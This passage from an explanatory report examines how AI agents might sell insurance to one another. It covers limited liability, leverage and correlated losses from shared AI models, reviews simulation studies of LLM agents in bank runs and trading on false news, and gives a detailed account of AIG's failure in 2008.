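For example, suppose the seller's other assets will be worth $110 if it manages them carefully. Neglecting them saves $10 of effort but creates a 20% chance of losing everything. If the seller expects to owe nothing, neglect costs it $22 on average, so it takes care. If bad news leads it to expect to owe $70, it would keep only $40 of the assets after paying. Neglect then costs it only $8 on average, less than the $10 it saves. The seller stops taking care once it expects to owe more than $60.

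Even if the seller's other assets are unrelated to the risk it insured, they become more likely to fail just when the buyer is more likely to need the money. A 2010 draft of the same paper shows that the buyer can prevent this by taking less than full cover. Some buyers will prefer full cover and accept the chance that the seller defaults.

### Optimists with borrowed money

The economist John Geanakoplos offers a theory of how risky assets end up with the people who are most optimistic about them. In slides for the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, he calls the people who value an asset most its "natural buyers" (Geanakoplos 2010). They may be more tolerant of risk or just more optimistic. Borrowing lets them buy more of the asset and push up its price.

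Bad news can reverse this process quickly. According to a press account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The rising fortunes of John Geanakoplos* (2009), lenders who become uncertain require borrowers to put up more of their own money for each loan. The optimists then have to sell, which lowers prices and leads lenders to require even more.

The economists Che and Sethi connect this kind of optimism to insurance. In their model, when credit default swaps are available, investors who are optimistic about a borrower sell protection instead of buying the borrower's bonds. They take on the borrower's default risk without paying for a bond, so they can make a larger bet with the same capital.

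An optimistic AI seller with $1,000 might post $20 of collateral behind each $100 policy and support 50 policies. If buyers demanded $50 per policy after bad news, it could support only 20 policies. It would have to cancel or buy its way out of the other 30 when protection was most expensive. Leverage would also let the optimistic middle insurer in the three-agent pool take its oversized share with less capital.

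### Whether buyers can protect themselves

Defenders of the market can reply that informed buyers will avoid weak sellers or insist on a discount. Harrington and colleagues cite a model in which an insurer that loses capital must charge less relative to its expected claims, because buyers care about its finances. If buyers can see how much capital a seller has and how much it has promised in total, they can work out what it is likely to pay, so a weak seller gains nothing from looking cheap.

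Evidence from credit default swaps partly supports this reply. *Counterparty Risk and Counterparty Choice in the Credit Default Swap Market* (Du, Gadgil and colleagues, 2015) used confidential trading records from 2010 to 2013 to compare the prices that the same buyer paid different sellers for the same contract on the same day. Doubling the market's measure of a seller's default risk lowered the price by only about 0.04%, a statistically insignificant effect. The paper reports that *Counterparty credit risk and the credit default swap market* (Arora, Gandhi and Longstaff, 2012) had found a statistically significant but trivially small effect.

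Buyers protected themselves by choosing whom to trade with. They were less likely to buy from dealers with poor credit, or from dealers likely to get into trouble at the same time as the borrower whose default they were insuring. Hedge funds were the most sensitive to a dealer's credit, and asset managers seemed to ignore it. Collateral, which the researchers could not observe, may explain part of the missing discount. The data also come from the years just after the financial crisis, when buyers had good reason to be careful.

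An AI agent that picks the lowest price would miss this protection, because financially weak and strong sellers charged almost the same price. It would have to check a seller's finances before comparing prices. For a $12 policy, a thorough check could cost more than the policy is worth, unless many buyers shared the result.

Some buyers also have little reason to care whether their insurer can pay. Harrington and Danzon note that state guaranty funds, which pay some of the claims on failed insurers, make customers less sensitive to the risk of failure. In liability insurance, a third party can bear the loss if both the insurer and its customer run out of money. The Insured Agents proposal could create the same problem because a service agent would buy cover mainly to satisfy its users. If users asked only for proof of a policy, the agent would do best to buy the cheapest one.

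*CDS as Insurance* (Stephens and Thompson, 2011) finds that when buyers cannot tell stable insurers from unstable ones, stable insurers have to compete on price and become less stable. More competition can have the same effect even when buyers know which insurers are stable. A 2020 version of the paper adds that speculators, who buy protection without owning the insured asset, choose less stable insurers.

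### An AI agent with a small balance

Suppose an owner puts $20 into an AI agent's wallet and tells the agent to sell insurance. If customers can claim only what is in the wallet, the same limited-liability calculation applies. An agent that maximises its expected balance would accept $2.22 for the $100 policy, without intending to cheat anyone. If the law made the owner responsible for the agent's debts, the lowest price would return to about $10, provided the owner had enough money to pay.

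Franchise value would restrain such an agent less than it restrains an established insurer, because an owner who can replace a failed agent with a new one under another name loses little reputation. A persistent identity with a valuable record would give the owner more to lose, but it would not give the agent more money to pay claims.

The owner may also be truly tolerant of risk. Someone with a thousand of these agents can afford to lose the $20 in any one of them, so the agents may charge low prices because their owner is wealthy. But if the agents are legally separate, a customer of one can collect only from that agent's wallet and not from the other 999.

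An insurer may also plausibly offer cheap cover because it underestimates the risk. New agents would have few past claims to learn from, and buyers could compare hundreds of offers at once and choose the lowest. Agents might also be rewarded for the number of policies they sell, since an owner who wants a platform to look busy might tolerate losses on them.

The problems that arise after the sale depend on what else the agent does. An agent that keeps its balance in stablecoins and has no other business has no illiquid investments to sell and no other assets to neglect. If it lends the balance out or also trades for its owner, it faces both problems.

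Even the simplest agent could have hidden exposures. On a public blockchain, a buyer can check that the agent's wallet contains $20, but the agent may have made its promises in private contracts elsewhere. Unless the buyer can see those contracts too, they cannot know how many customers the $20 would have to cover.

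## The view that shared AI models are a greater danger than hubs

Buyers who worry that a large insurer may be unable to pay could spread their cover among many small ones. This protects them only if the small insurers do not all get into trouble at once. Thousands of agents with different owners may run on the same few AI models, and a flaw in one model could lead every agent that uses it to make the same mistake in the same week. The agents could also react to bad news in the same way, all withdrawing their money or refusing to sell cover at the same time. A market of small agents could then be as fragile as a market with one hub, and the danger would be harder to see because no participant looks too big.

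### How correlation limits the benefit of spreading risk

Suppose n agents each face a loss with standard deviation σ. The correlation ρ between two losses is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If every pair of losses has the same correlation, the variance of the total is the sum of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

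σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks as more agents join, but ρ stays the same. With 1,000 agents and σ = 1, the standard deviation of the average loss is about 0.03 if the losses are independent and about 0.32 if their correlation is 0.1. Ten independent agents would spread the risk about as well as 1,000 correlated ones.

| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
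| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between agents' losses can mean that losses in an occasional year are several times higher than usual. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy a $100 policy against a loss that has an average chance of 10% a year. In nine years out of ten, 7% of the agents suffer the loss. In the other year, a flaw in a shared model raises this to 37%. Across all years, the correlation between any two agents' losses is 0.09.

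At $12 per policy, the sellers collect $12,000 a year. If they also have $8,000 of capital between them, they have $20,000 to pay claims. That easily covers the $7,000 they owe in an ordinary year, but not the roughly $37,000 they owe in a bad one. In a bad year, a single hub would pay about 54 cents on the dollar. Ten sellers with 100 policies each would have $2,000 apiece and owe about $3,700, so all ten would fail and also pay about 54 cents on the dollar. If the losses were independent, each of the ten would owe about $1,000 a year and would rarely fail.

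### How few models the agents depend on

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, reports that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers and warns that correlated losses are a serious risk. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells cover for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in how insurers see these risks. However, the report also recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at model providers, on the grounds that such losses are currently uninsurable.

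The 80% figure can be used to roughly estimate the correlation. If the three providers have equal shares, two agents picked at random use the same one at least 21% of the time. If agents with the same provider had a correlation of 0.5 and all other pairs had none, the average correlation would be about 0.1. The 0.5 is only an assumption. A provider sells several models, and two agents on the same model may have different tools and instructions.

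Agents that trade shares show a similar dependence. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that 12 used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and 14 used news as an input. Some of the released programs now support newer models, but their users could still all choose the same one.

Using different providers does not guarantee different mistakes either. Wang and Saxena cite one study that found correlated errors across more than 350 language models, and another in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If that figure was calculated with the formula above, the correlation between the forecasters was about 0.68.

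Regulators share the concern. Wang and Saxena recount that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. Democrats on a congressional committee sent the head of the US markets regulator 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether they herd. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, summarises earlier warnings from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, and two other international bodies. They warned that reliance on the same suppliers and correlated model behaviour could amplify existing weaknesses.

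These warnings are not backed by measurements of the danger. Gong argues that stability depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are and how closely firms' systems are linked. This framework is theoretical. Its one empirical exercise examines how share prices react to news of AI agents' capabilities, which does not validate the framework.

### The FRAIL experiments

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) built a simulator called FRAIL, with three settings, to test directly whether AI agents flee together.

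In the bank run, 15 agents have a total of 15 units of money in a bank. An agent that stays to the end receives 1.114 per unit if the bank survives, while one that withdraws gets 1. The bank has little cash, so it has to sell long-term assets at a discount to pay agents that withdraw. It can survive as long as withdrawals stay below about 8.5 units, which is more than half of the money.

In the debt rollover, eight agents have lent to a borrower whose first assets mature in round 4 of 7. The loans come due in pairs starting in round 1, and each lender then chooses whether to demand repayment or extend the loan. If too many demand repayment early, the borrower has to sell assets at 70% of their value and may default.

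The third setting is a crowdfunding campaign that needs pledges from 14 of 15 agents. If it fails, the agents get their pledges back and lose only some interest.

Fu and colleagues tested seven models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6. They ran five episodes for each combination of model, setting and rules. Under the baseline rules, agents could not communicate and saw only totals from the previous round.

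At baseline, 77% of the bank runs and 83% of the debt rollovers ended in failure, although everyone would have been paid in full if all the agents had stayed. Of the 29 debt failures, 26 happened before the borrower's first assets matured. The crowdfunding campaign failed in only 23% of episodes, probably because waiting did not damage anyone else's position.

Copies of a model often succeeded or failed consistently within a setting, but their results could differ between settings. Four of the seven models let the bank fail in all five episodes. DeepSeek saved it in all five, but let the borrower default in all five episodes of the debt setting. A model that prevents one kind of crisis may therefore fail to prevent another.

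### Promises to stay

Fu and colleagues then let agents commit to staying, or to keeping their pledge in the crowdfunding campaign. The simulator enforced these promises. They tried three arrangements:

- **Paid commitments.** The bank, borrower or founder offers agents money for a binding promise. It pays only if the episode ends well.
- **Unpaid agreements.** The bank, borrower or founder asks for promises without paying for them. An agent can leave after giving one round's notice.
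- **Coalitions.** The depositors, lenders or backers organise themselves. A member that wants to leave has to give notice and cannot rejoin.

Adding up the results for all seven models gives the number of successes out of 35 episodes:

| Arrangement | Bank survives | Borrower pays all debts | Project launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Paid commitments | 19 | 18 | 34 |
| Unpaid agreements | 25 | 22 | 30 |
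| Coalitions | 26 | 20 | 30 |

In the bank and debt settings, paying agents to stay worked less well than the free arrangements. The promised payments counted as debts, which weakened the bank or borrower, so it used them sparingly. In the bank run, agents pledged an average of 8.9 units under paid commitments and 11.9 in coalitions.

Early promises were most closely tied to success. When agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of episodes succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Agents also received fresher information under these arrangements, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the promises from that of the information.

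The arrangements did not help every model. With one version of GPT-5.6, the bank still failed in all five episodes with coalitions, and with the other it failed in four. Each combination had only five episodes, so results for a single model are very uncertain. A model that failed all five could still have a true success rate of up to about 43%. The overall pattern is more certain. In a follow-up with four of the models, the bank survived only 3 of 20 baseline episodes, even after the researchers gave it more cash and better returns.

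### What FRAIL can say about shared models

Every episode in FRAIL used copies of a single model, so the results cannot show whether a mix of models would have done better. FRAIL also had no human comparison group, and according to economic theory, people can run on a sound bank too. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which success was possible but failure was likely without coordination.

The instructions may also have encouraged withdrawals. The model was told to simulate a depositor, rather than to manage an owner's money, and was reminded that heavy withdrawals may indicate elevated risk. Each agent gave a probability of leaving, and the simulator used it to draw the outcome at random. A 7% chance of leaving in each of the 12 rounds would be enough to remove 58% of the deposits on average and make the bank fail, but by the later rounds of the baseline, the agents' average stated probability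 had risen towards 53%.

No agent in FRAIL sold insurance. The nearest equivalent in insurance would be an insurer agent that has borrowed its capital from other agents, or whose customers can cancel for a refund. If those lenders or customers all lost confidence in it at once, it could run out of money before any claim arrived.

### A simulation of the 2023 bank runs

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, February 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which depositors could communicate. It simulated three banks, based on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. An older model, GPT-4.1 mini, decided whether each depositor withdrew and could write a short post for others to read in the next round.

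In the main AI simulation, Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30% of its deposits. First Republic started with stronger finances but failed too, after losing 40%. The regional bank lost 6% and survived. This sequence matches the order of events in 2023, but it comes from a single run, and the researchers had scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline.

Rajan and Ruaño also ran 4,900 simulations with different settings. First Republic failed in 20% of runs when the banks shared some depositors but had no other links, and in 85% when news of the first bank's trouble could also spread through social networks and directly between banks. They do not make clear whether AI made the decisions in these runs, but they report that depositors following a simple formula produced the same pattern. The links between depositors therefore seem to matter more than the use of AI.

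A smaller test in the same paper, more directly relevant to shared models, compared the model's choices with those of people in a laboratory bank-run experiment. Both moved towards the safer bank as the risky one became more fragile, but the model's choices varied less than people's. Copies of one model may therefore act more alike than a group of people, though the evidence comes from one old model and one experiment.

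### Trading agents in a simulated market

In a study of agents that sell shares, Wang and Saxena gave three models a holding of 300 shares and an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one stock, with agents that followed these measured responses. Other traders knew what the stock was worth and bought when it became cheap. The false report alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 5% or more in 2% of runs. With 200 agents this happened in 92% of runs, and with 300 it happened in every run, whichever of the three models they used. Each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes, faster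 than the other traders could absorb them.

Even without false news, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened a crash that had begun elsewhere, increasing the price drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna agents never traded on price changes alone, so they had no effect on the crash.

Simple rules can be worse than AI judgement. When Wang and Saxena gave every agent a rule to sell after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the limit. If insurer agents all stopped selling cover after the same size of loss, protection could disappear in a similar way, although no one has tested this.

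The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the depth of the market. These simulations describe a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash every time. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to hold the same stock and react the same way.

### When acting alike is harmless

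Agents that act alike can also make a market more stable if they are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market of language models and traders who bought and sold at random. As the models replaced the random traders, prices moved closer to the asset's true value. Acting alike becomes dangerous when the information the agents share is wrong. According to Wang and Saxena, the same paper found that models reading the same misleading commentary mispriced the asset together, and that more capable models acted more alike.

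Better models could therefore make ordinary insurance prices more accurate and still leave the market exposed to a rare shared mistake. Years of accurate prices would then be little evidence of how the market would fare in a year when that mistake happened.

### Whether variety among agents helps

Defenders of a market with many agents can reply that owners will choose different models, give them different instructions and run them at different times. Wang and Saxena tested each of these changes:

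| Agents in the market | Runs with a crash after false news, 200 agents | Runs with a crash after false news, 400 agents | Fall in the outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model (DeepSeek) | 92% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Different decision times | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

Mixing models did not help against the false report, because all three models sold in response to it. It did help in the outside crash, because a third of the agents in the mixed market used GPT-5.6 Luna, which ignored price changes. Mixing therefore protects a market only against mistakes that the models do not share.

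Some models are also less likely than others to act on false news. When Wang and Saxena replayed two false news items from 2013 and 2023, GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually because the report needed confirmation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of theirs.

Giving agents different instructions helped a smaller population, because agents acting for long-term savers and value investors kept their shares. But different instructions can also make a crash worse. GPT-5.6 Luna agents had no effect on the outside crash until the researchers told some of them to follow price trends. With that change, 400 agents deepened the crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

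Spreading out the decisions worked best. In the main simulations, every agent decided once every four minutes. When each agent had its own interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents caused one in 97%.

A mixture can even make a market less stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that when all the traders used the same advanced model, prices stayed close to what economists expect of fully rational traders. When one Gemini 3 Flash agent traded with five agents based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, it learned to exploit them and made the market more volatile. The largest models may have seen some of the test material during training, which weakens the evidence that they trade rationally.

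### Whether people are any better

Human institutions also herd, even without a shared AI model. Rajan and Ruaño cite payments data showing that 22 American banks suffered run-like withdrawals in March 2023, driven by a few large depositors. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day.

Human insurers can also withdraw from a market together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how terrorism cover collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. A milder example is the filings by 60 or more American insurers in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies.

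The case against shared models therefore depends on AI agents being more alike than the people and firms they replace. The laboratory comparison by Rajan and Ruaño is only weak evidence that they are. AI agents also act faster, and when they check the market every few minutes, anyone trying to correct a mistake has little time. In the simulated market, the outside crash deepened to 35.9% when 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes.

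### When a hub insures losses that arrive together

In the same market, agents that share a model may suffer losses together, and a few insurers may cover most of those losses. Limited liability makes this combination more likely.

Take the earlier example, in which 1,000 clients suffer $7,000 of losses in an ordinary year and $37,000 in one year out of ten. Suppose a risk-neutral hub with $8,000 of capital covers them all. It has nothing left after a bad year, so it breaks even when its total premium P satisfies

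0.9 × (8,000 + P − 7,000) = 8,000,

which gives P = $7,889, or $7.89 per policy. If the losses were independent, the hub would almost never fail and would need about $10 per policy. The correlation lowers its price because its customers bear most of the loss in a bad year. At $7.89, the hub would then pay them only 43 cents on the dollar.

A sound insurer would still need to charge at least $10, so buyers who compare only prices would choose the hub. The hub would then hold most of the correlated risk without enough capital to cover it. When it failed, customers who needed its payments to settle their own debts might default too.

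Shared models could also make the mistake harder to notice. When insurers make independent errors, a buyer can see that the lowest offer is unusually cheap. If they all use the same model and it underestimates a $10 average loss by $3, they all quote about $7 and the price looks normal. The hub may use the same flawed model to choose its clients and decide how much capital to keep.

A hub can be safer than small insurers if its clients use different models. Suppose the 1,000 clients are split evenly among three models, each with an independent 10% chance of a bad year. A hub that charges $12 per policy has $20,000 in capital and premiums. If one model has a bad year, the hub owes about $17,000 and can pay. If three insurers instead split this money equally and each covered one model's users, the insurer for the model with the bad year would owe about $12,333 but have only $6,667.

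In this example, at least one of the three small insurers would fail in 27% of years, while the hub would fail in about 3%, when two or more models went wrong in the same year. The hub loses that advantage if the models share a flaw, as all three did with the false news report. The advantage also depends on the hub knowing which model each client uses, but an owner may be able to switch an agent to another model without telling its insurer.

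## What the failure of AIG shows

American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets, was close to bankruptcy when the US government rescued it in September 2008. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products had sold banks protection on very large amounts of debt and could not meet their demands for collateral. AIG is now the standard example of a hub that fails. The evidence comes from a human market, but official investigators published AIG's contracts, payments and losses in unusual detail.

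### How AIG came to insure $527 billion of debt

AIG Financial Products sold its first credit default swap in 1998, in a deal with JP Morgan. AIG covered losses on a pool of debts beyond an agreed limit, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010). If the limit was 20%, other investors bore the losses up to that point and AIG paid for the rest. AIG recorded no capital charge when it signed these contracts, and the Panel thinks this encouraged it to charge too little and sell too much.

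By the end of 2007, the contracts covered $527 billion of debt. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) divides this into $230 billion of corporate loans, $149 billion of prime mortgages, $70 billion of other corporate debt, and $78 billion of multi-sector collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO collects the payments on many debts and passes them to investors in order of priority, so junior investors bear the first losses. Multi-sector CDOs mixed several kinds of debt. About three-quarters of those AIG insured had some exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit.

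European banks bought most of the cover on corporate loans and prime mortgages, mainly to reduce the capital that regulators made them hold. A former chief executive of AIG called these deals a "balance sheet rental". Under the international rules of the time, a bank with $1 billion of corporate loans needed $80 million of capital, or 8%. If AIG insured everything except the first $80 million of losses, the rules treated the other $920 million as a claim on AIG's French bank, which counted as much safer than the loans. The capital required for that part fell from $73.6 million to $14.7 million.

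The buyers of protection on CDOs had other motives. Société Générale, the largest buyer, owned the securities and wanted to insure them. Goldman Sachs, the second largest, said it was an intermediary, buying protection from AIG and selling it to its own clients.

AIG decided in December 2005 to stop insuring new subprime CDOs because, according to its lawyers, lending standards had fallen. It kept its existing contracts and hedged very little of the risk. The managers of some CDOs could replace old debts with new ones, and by September 2008 about 26% of the debts behind AIG's CDO contracts dated from 2006 and 2007, the worst years for mortgage lending.

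### Why AIG saw little danger

AIG's models estimated that almost none of the debts would default. In August 2007 the head of Financial Products, Joseph Cassano, told investors it was hard to imagine a scenario "that would see us losing $1 in any of those transactions". The Congressional Oversight Panel finds this odd, since the buyers clearly thought there was something worth insuring. The models also left out the risk that the CDOs would fall in price and buyers would then demand collateral.

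AIG could sell so much protection without setting money aside because it had a AAA credit rating. Only four other financial companies had that rating from Standard & Poor's in 2005. It let AIG borrow cheaply and offer contracts with easy collateral terms. AIG lost the rating in March 2005, and McDonald and Paulson report that it sold more than half of its CDO protection after two downgrades that year.

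Most of the contracts required collateral only if the insured securities lost more than a set percentage of their value. The threshold was 8% for Société Générale, 4% for Goldman, and zero for the Royal Bank of Scotland. The thresholds often depended on AIG's credit rating. If AIG had insured a $100 CDO with an 8% threshold and the CDO's price fell to $90, AIG would owe $2 of collateral. If a downgrade then removed the threshold, AIG would owe $10 in total, although the CDO had not lost any more value.

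### The amount insured and the amount lost

Accounts of AIG often quote the amount of debt it insured as if it were the size of its losses. The figures from McDonald and Paulson and the Congressional Oversight Panel are very far apart:

| Measure | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| All derivatives held by AIG Financial Products, 2007 | 2,660 |
| Debt covered by credit default swaps, end of 2007 | 527 |
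| Part of this in multi-sector CDOs | 78 |
| Fall in the market value of the swaps, 2007 and 2008 | 40 |
| Collateral demanded on the CDO swaps by 16 September 2008 | 34 |
| First loss from an actual default, late 2008 | 0.015 |

The $40 billion is a loss in the contracts' market value. When default becomes more likely, new protection costs more, so a seller that charged the earlier, lower price has lost money even if every borrower is still paying. More than 90% of this loss came from the CDO contracts. On the $379 billion of cover that European banks had bought, AIG lost about $0.4 billion in 2008, or 0.1% of the amount insured.

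Financial Products earned $949 million in 2006, its best year up to then. Its 2007 loss of $11.5 billion was about twice its total earnings since 1994.

### How AIG ran out of cash

Buyers began to demand collateral in the summer of 2007. The CDOs rarely traded, so AIG and its customers argued for months about what they were worth. AIG's position weakened as rating agencies downgraded the CDOs and other large firms reported losses on similar securities. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. McDonald and Paulson give the demands on the CDO contracts, in billions of dollars:

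| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral paid | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| 12 September | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 September | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| 16 September | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

AIG's bond-lending programme, a separate part of the company, was losing cash at the same time. AIG's life insurance companies lent bonds to banks and took cash as collateral. A lender of bonds normally keeps this cash in safe, short-term investments because it must repay it when the borrower returns the bond. By the end of 2007, AIG had put 65% of the cash into securities that depended on house prices and mortgage defaults. The programme held $88.4 billion at its peak that year.

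When banks became worried about AIG, they returned the bonds and asked for their cash, but AIG could not sell the mortgage securities at acceptable prices. The banks demanded about $24 billion between 12 and 30 September, and AIG paid out $5.2 billion on 15 September alone. To keep the programme going, AIG had begun to lend bonds for less cash than they were worth, sometimes as little as 90% of their value.

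Some of these dangers were visible before AIG failed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, quotes an August 2008 list of concerns about AIG. The list includes losses from securities lending and the clauses that would increase collateral demands after a downgrade.

### The rescue and what it cost

On 16 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered AIG a credit line of $85 billion. By the end of the month AIG had used about $61 billion, of which $35.3 billion went to Financial Products for collateral and maturing debts. Another $13.3 billion went into the insurance subsidiaries. The government increased its help in October and November 2008 and again in March 2009, and its total commitment reached $182.3 billion.

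Further downgrades would have brought more collateral demands. Federal Reserve officials told the GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, that the company's rating was a critical consideration in the later help for AIG. In November the New York Fed set up a company called Maiden Lane III to end the CDO contracts. The Fed lent it $24.3 billion and AIG put in $5 billion. Maiden Lane III bought the insured CDOs from AIG's customers for their market value of about $27 billion, and the customers cancelled their protection in return.

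The customers also kept $35 billion of collateral, so they received about $62 billion in total, the full amount insured. Société Générale received $16.5 billion, Goldman Sachs $14.0 billion and Deutsche Bank $8.5 billion. McDonald and Paulson put the rescue's direct benefit to AIG's CDO customers at $17.7 billion, the collateral AIG paid after the government stepped in. They exclude the $18.5 billion of collateral AIG had already paid and the market value of the CDOs, which belonged to the customers anyway.

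The Congressional Oversight Panel criticises the government for not asking creditors to share the cost. UBS was willing to accept 2% less if the other banks did the same, but the New York Fed obtained no concessions from them. By then it had little bargaining power, because few believed it would let AIG go bankrupt after rescuing it. However, the price of insurance against AIG's default suggests that investors still thought a default was possible.

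The government eventually recovered the full $182.3 billion and made a profit of $22.7 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* (2012). The Treasury received $5.0 billion of the profit and the Federal Reserve $17.7 billion. The profit does not mean that the rescue was a safe investment, since in mid-2010 the Congressional Budget Office still expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion.

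### Whether one seller held too much risk

The simplest explanation for AIG's failure is that too much risk ended up with one seller. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that supervisors had recognised early on that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk instead of spreading it, but trusted Wall Street to know what it was doing. Dealers tried to balance the protection they sold with protection they bought, but AIG mostly sold it, so its whole CDO book would lose money if house prices fell.

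AIG accounted for less than 1% of the market for credit default swaps, which covered more than $60 trillion of debt in 2007. Its share of the real risk was larger, because many of the contracts in that total offset each other, but it was a hub mainly for one kind of security.

Splitting the same contracts among ten smaller sellers would not have reduced the losses, which would have hit all ten at once. But concentration affected the timing of the demands for collateral. Because everyone had bought from AIG, one round of downgrades increased those demands by $8.6 billion in one day. Sellers with different ratings might have had more time to meet them, unless the agencies downgraded them all at once.

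AIG's size also hid how much it had, in effect, borrowed. McDonald and Paulson note that selling protection on a bond is like borrowing money to buy it. At the end of 2007, AIG reported assets of 11 times its equity, but the figure was about 16 with the insured debt included. AIG did not publicly disclose that it had insured multi-sector CDOs until August 2007, so earlier buyers of protection could not have made this calculation for the riskiest part of its portfolio.

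### Whether the mortgage losses would have sunk AIG anyway

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that mortgage securities were highly correlated, since borrowers defaulted across the country at the same time. The securities had been considered safe because good loans in one region were expected to offset losses in another. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the supposedly safest CDO tranches and, along with AIG, suffered some of the greatest losses. In 2007 Citigroup reported losses of about $18 billion on subprime CDOs, and Merrill reported about $17 billion.

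These losses are strong evidence that spreading the risk more widely would not have solved the problem. Several very large institutions held the same kind of security, trusted the same credit ratings and made the same mistake. McDonald and Paulson estimate that real estate made up 24% of AIG's assets, counting the debt it had insured. The figure was 21% at Citigroup and 32% at Bank of America, both of which also needed government support.

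Risks were also correlated within AIG. Its securities lending business increased its purchases of mortgage securities in late 2005, just as Financial Products was deciding that new subprime business was too risky. If house prices fell, both businesses would need cash at the same time, and the Congressional Oversight Panel doubts that AIG could have measured the combined risk.

AIG's executives argued that the securities were "money good", meaning they would pay in full if AIG could wait. McDonald and Paulson tested this by following the securities until October 2014. By then, the CDOs in Maiden Lane III had lost 12% of their original face value, and 59% of them had suffered some loss. The mortgage securities from the lending business had lost 5.1%. About a third of the principal was still outstanding, so further losses were possible.

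The claim was therefore false, although the eventual losses were much smaller than the market prices of 2008 implied. Maiden Lane III bought its CDOs at 47% of face value and made a 35% return on them, mostly from interest and principal payments. But when it sold what was left, mainly in 2012, buyers still paid only about 50% of face value. Panic may explain part of the low price in 2008, but it cannot explain why the price was still so low four years later.

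### Whether demands for cash brought AIG down

The collateral demands and the withdrawals from securities lending best explain why AIG ran out of money on 16 September. By then, it had paid hardly any claims for actual defaults. If the contracts had required payment only when a CDO missed its payments, AIG would have had much more time.

In 2008 AIG lost about $21 billion on securities lending and $28.6 billion on credit default swaps. It is hard to say which mattered more, because worries about the swaps led the borrowers of AIG's bonds to ask for their cash back, and those withdrawals left AIG less money for collateral on the swaps. McDonald and Paulson calculate that at least $58 billion of the government's help went to problems caused by securities lending, more than popular accounts focused on derivatives would lead one to expect.

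State insurance regulators insist that the lending programme alone would not have made the life insurance companies insolvent. McDonald and Paulson find that eight of the 11 largest would have ended 2008 with negative capital without the money they received after the rescue. Both statements can be true if the companies, which faced a turbulent market, could have wound down the programme slowly in a calmer one.

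Time alone might not have saved AIG. It began 2008 with equity of about $96 billion and lost $99.3 billion during the year, much of it after the rescue. McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG was short of cash and also had a solvency problem. The correlated fall in mortgage securities damaged AIG's finances, and the terms of its contracts turned that damage into a demand for cash within days. Concentration is the weakest of the three explanations for AIG's own collapse and has more to do with what would have happened to its customers without the rescue.

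### Whether AIG's customers could have survived its default

If AIG had gone bankrupt on 16 September, its swap customers could have kept the collateral they already had, because American bankruptcy law exempts such contracts from the usual freeze on creditors' claims. They would have lost most or all of the shortfall and kept the uninsured CDOs. McDonald and Paulson compared the shortfall with the equity of the six banks that were owed the most:

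| Bank | Shortfall, billions of dollars | Share of the bank's equity | Asset sales to restore its ratio of equity to assets, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | 4.2 | 7.6% | 128 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2.5 | 5.4% | 59 |
| Merrill Lynch | 1.0 | 2.7% | 24 |
| UBS | 1.0 | 2.4% | 43 |
| DZ Bank | 0.7 | 7.0% | 47 |
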